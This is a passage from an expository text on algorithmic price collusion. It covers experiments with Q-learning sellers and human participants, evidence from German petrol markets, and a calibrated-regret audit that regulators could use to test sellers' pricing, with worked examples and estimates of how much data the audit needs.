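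The two-seller result does not depend much on the chosen settings. In Werner's 2022 draft of *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, the average two-seller price was above 3 in more than 93 per cent of settings. The three-seller average was above 1 in 99 per cent of settings but never exceeded 2.4, about the level that people reached in their last game. The three-seller average overstates how common collusion was, since the published version reports that 53 per cent of the learned strategies across all three-seller settings charged the Nash price.

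The algorithms had two advantages over people. The first was far more practice. In the winning two-seller settings, each algorithm made about 100 million random price choices, which would take about 2,850 years at one round every 15 minutes. Werner, like Calvano and colleagues, replies that a firm could train its program in a simulation. The second advantage was that the algorithms were tested with the partners they had trained with, while the people played with strangers. Testing the algorithms with new partners would be a fairer comparison. The 100 best-scoring two-seller algorithms might still keep prices high if paired with one another, because they all learned the same rule. But only 19 per cent of strategies from ordinary runs with the winning settings followed that rule, so many new pairs would probably fail to keep prices high.

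### Mixed markets

That rule is a form of win-stay, lose-shift. It charges 4 after a round in which everyone charged 4 or everyone charged 1, and otherwise charges 1. Werner froze the best-scoring algorithms and let people play against them. The table gives average prices over all three games.

| Sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person, one algorithm | 2.61 |
| Two algorithms | 3.97 |
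| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one algorithm | 1.32 |
| One person, two algorithms | 2.48 |
| Three algorithms | 2.26 |

With two sellers, replacing one person with an algorithm made no significant difference to prices, which rose only when both sellers were algorithms. With three sellers, a single algorithm seems to have lowered prices (p = 0.07), because the two people had to coordinate to bring the algorithm back to the high price, and they usually failed.

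With three sellers, the punishment in this rule is too weak to deter price cuts. A seller who cuts to 3 for one round earns 180, then 20 in the next round while everyone charges 1. The total of 200 is more than the 160 from two rounds of cooperation. With two sellers, the cut earns 180 and then 30, less than the 240 from cooperating. Some participants facing two algorithms exploited the weak punishment by alternating between 3 and 1, which earns an average of 100 per round. Werner estimates that 29 per cent of participants in these markets played this way in the last game, while 48 per cent cooperated.

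### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2024) looks for similar effects in German petrol markets. It identifies local markets where stations had adopted pricing software, including some where an algorithm competed with a station that apparently still had a human manager. According to Werner's summary, margins in markets with two stations rose only if both adopted an algorithm. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) describes the price increase after both stations switched from manual pricing as substantial.

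This matches Werner's two-seller result, where one algorithm changed little and two raised prices. It does not prove that the petrol algorithms learned to collude, because software can raise margins in other ways. Werner mentions better demand forecasts and outsourcing pricing to a developer. Forecasts explain the pattern less well, since they should also help a station whose rival still sets prices by hand. A shared developer fits better because, if both stations bought the same program, its designer could have programmed it to avoid undercutting, without any learning.

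The timing of adoption can also bias any comparison of this kind. Firms choose when to buy software, and two neighbouring stations might both buy it when local demand is growing or a competitor has closed, in which case margins would have risen anyway. A convincing study requires stations that adopted the software for reasons unrelated to local conditions.

Petrol pricing algorithms may also work differently from the simulated ones. According to Werner, the known examples use neural networks and learn from existing data sets, not from their own experiments in the market. If collusion in the simulations depends on two sellers experimenting together, collusion in petrol markets would need a different explanation.

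### Higher prices from faster pricing

Software can also commit a firm to reacting to its rival in a predictable way, for example by letting it change prices faster than the rival. Brown and MacKay (2023) study this kind of competition in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*.

Suppose one seller in the two-seller logit market sets its price once a week, while the other can reprice at any moment and always picks the most profitable reply. The slow seller knows that if it charges more, the fast one will too. Its best price is therefore 1.64, above the Nash price of 1.473, and the fast seller replies with 1.55. The slow seller earns 0.237 and the fast one earns 0.295, compared with 0.223 each at the Nash price.

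This market has a profit index of 0.38 and a price index of about 0.26. Neither seller threatens the other or makes a mistake, and the fast one considers only its current profit. A researcher who assumed that both sellers set prices at the same time would wrongly suspect collusion.

Differences in repricing speed do not easily explain the petrol results, because they should raise margins most when only one station has fast software. But a field study of online shops would have to rule out this explanation, because some sellers reprice every few minutes and others once a day.

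### What each kind of evidence lacks

Field researchers usually cannot see the algorithm, so they cannot force a price cut and watch the reaction. They often do not know the seller's costs either. In the logit market, a price of 1.80 has a price index of 0.72 if the unit cost is 1, but it is the Nash price if the cost is 1.38. Even if researchers know the costs, the competitive price also depends on how many buyers would leave at prices nobody has charged.

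Researchers also cannot rerun a real market, such as a town with two petrol stations, as they can restart a simulation of two sellers 1,000 times with new random seeds. Studying many towns helps, but less so if the stations share suppliers, brands and software, because the towns are then not fully independent observations.

Simulations avoid these problems because the researcher writes the rules, but someone then has to show that the rules resemble a real market. Bichler and colleagues point out that few firms may use Q-learning, but Werner cites some evidence that firms use related methods, including a report by Alibaba researchers on a pricing system with a form of Q-learning. Werner also cites a 2024 survey in which 27 per cent of third-party pricing tools were said to be self-learning, while 44 per cent used fixed rules or other simple methods. A result about two Q-learning sellers is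 therefore weak evidence about a typical pair of online shops. Most simulations also leave out managers who override the software.

Laboratory experiments put real people in a market with known costs, but Werner's participants played only 53 rounds and earned only 11.30 euros on average. Professional managers with years of experience in one market might collude more.

### An audit of one seller's data

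Hartline, Long and Zhang propose a test for real markets that needs neither the algorithm nor the exact cost. They consider a seller non-collusive if it approximately best-responds to the market it faces, including its rivals' current prices. For a seller that is still learning, they require its calibrated regret to shrink towards zero. If the seller's unit cost is $c$, this regret is

$$R(c) = \max_{\sigma} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(\sigma(p_t)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p_t)) - (p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big].$$

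Here $p_t$ is the price in round $t$, $x_t(p)$ is the quantity the seller would have sold at price $p$, and $\sigma$ is a rule that replaces each price with another. The regulator knows only a range of possible costs, so it uses the cost in this range that gives the lowest regret. A seller whose regret vanishes for at least one cost in the range is plausibly non-collusive.

Comparing a seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned would be too lenient. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, one seller always charges 0.66. The other can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would have earned the second seller more, so it passes this test. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret measures this missed profit.

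For each round, the auditor needs the price, the quantity sold, and the probability that the program would choose each possible price. The auditor can use these probabilities to estimate sales at other prices. If a program charges 0.52 in a tenth of rounds, the auditor multiplies sales in those rounds by ten and counts zero for the rest. The average across all rounds is a fair estimate of sales per round if the program had always charged 0.52.

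### A worked example

The following calculation uses the market from the same paper. In each round, one buyer arrives and values each of two products at a random amount between 0 and 1. The sellers' costs are 0.1 and 0.2, and the equilibrium prices are about 0.50 and 0.55.

Suppose the sellers collude at 0.60 and 0.66, but the low-cost seller charges 0.52 in a random tenth of rounds. The auditor estimates from the data that this seller sells to 34.2 per cent of buyers at 0.60 and 42.2 per cent at 0.52. At its true cost, it earns $0.50 \times 0.342 = 0.171$ per round from the higher price and $0.42 \times 0.422 = 0.177$ from the lower one. The difference is 0.0062, and the seller charged 0.60 in nine tenths of rounds, so its regret is $0.9 \times 0.0062 = 0.0056$.

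| Assumed cost | Regret per round |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0056 |
| 0.15 | 0.0020 |
| 0.18 | about 0 |

Under an audit that fails sellers with a regret above 0.005, this seller fails at its true cost but passes if the regulator considers a cost of 0.15 possible. At a higher cost, each additional sale earns less profit, so a high price with fewer sales looks sensible.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* shows with real learning algorithms that assuming a higher cost can lower a seller's estimated regret. Two memoryless Q-learning sellers in this market mostly settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65. The low-cost seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. The paper therefore recommends investigating what costs are reasonable in the market, and suggests that third-party pricing programs could be required to record the costs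 that sellers enter.

### How much data the audit needs

Suppose the auditor accepts a regret of $r$, fails sellers at $2r$, and wants each decision to be correct with probability $1-\alpha$. A sufficient number of rounds is

$$T = 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{r}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{1}{\underline\pi}+1\right)^{2},$$

where $k$ is the number of prices, $\bar p$ the highest price and $\underline\pi$ the lowest probability with which the seller charges any of them. The example has two prices and a lowest probability of 0.1. With $r = 0.0025$ and 95 per cent confidence, it needs about 280 million rounds. With 19 prices between 0.05 and 0.95, each charged at least 1 per cent of the time, the number is about 10 trillion.

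These are worst-case guarantees, and an estimate can be useful much earlier. The Q-learning simulation ran for only a million rounds. But the formal test adds an error margin to the estimated regret. With that simulation's rate of exploration, the margin would still be about 150, more than ten thousand times any sensible threshold, so every seller would fail. The refined paper acknowledges that the audit currently suits online markets with very frequent sales, and leaves reducing the data requirement as an open problem.

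The original audit required sellers to charge every price occasionally. The refined version drops this requirement but makes the least favourable assumption about prices the seller never charges. If a seller has never charged less than 0.50, the auditor assumes that every buyer might have bought at 0.45. A competitive seller that always charges 0.50 and a Q-learning seller that has stopped exploring would therefore both fail. The burden of proof is on the seller, who can meet it by adding random prices at some cost in profit.

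### Which sellers would pass

The following results assume that the auditor has enough data and knows the seller's cost.

| Reason for the high price | Audit result |
|---|---|
| Both sellers fear punishment, or never learned that a cut pays | Both fail |
| A no-regret learner faces a fixed price distribution | The learner passes, its rival fails |
| Capacity limits raise the Nash price | Both pass |
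| One seller reprices faster | The fast one passes; the slow one depends on the length of a round |

Two sellers who fear retaliation may be making the best long-run choice, but they fail the test because it holds the rival's prices fixed. Hartline, Long and Zhang accept this because they regard high prices that depend on fear of retaliation as collusion. Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. Their answer, in effect, is that the court could require software with low regret. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a known method for converting any algorithm that does as well as the best single price into one with low calibrated regret, so firms could comply without giving up learning software.

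In the logit example, whether the slow seller passes the audit depends on how a round is defined. If a round lasts as long as the slow seller's price, the sales data already include the fast seller's reaction, and the slow seller passes. If the auditor uses shorter rounds and holds the fast seller's price at 1.55, the slow seller has a regret of about 0.017, or 7 per cent of its profit, and could fail without having colluded.

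Sellers who are simply bad at pricing also fail the audit. The refined paper treats this as acceptable because good algorithms are readily available and a firm has little reason to use a bad one. A regulator can therefore use the audit to find harmful pricing, but would need other evidence to call it collusion.

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) raises a different objection. Real sellers' prices vary for reasons an auditor cannot explain, so even honest sellers have some regret, and a practical threshold has to allow for it. Sellers can coordinate these variations without changing their individual price distributions or having more regret than honest sellers. Suppose two sellers each charge 1.40 half the time and 1.60 the other half. If they choose independently, a buyer can find 1.40 in three quarters of rounds, but if they always charge the same price, only in half. The coordination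 hurts buyers, but the sellers would still pass a threshold lenient enough for honest sellers.

Banning such correlation would also rule out ordinary responses to shared demand, such as hotels all charging more on busy days. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proves that correlation can also arise from learning itself. For a broad class of algorithms, there are games in which sellers with vanishing calibrated regret never get close to a Nash equilibrium, even on average over time. Their prices instead approach a correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern of prices in which no seller gains by systematically replacing one price with another.

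The theorem does not show that this happens in every pricing market, and Bichler and colleagues proved that prices converge to the Nash price or one next to it in some simple markets. But where a market has correlated equilibria with higher prices, defining competition as the Nash price is too strict for learning sellers. The refined paper allows for this in its simulation by comparing the Q-learning sellers' prices with those in the most profitable correlated equilibrium.
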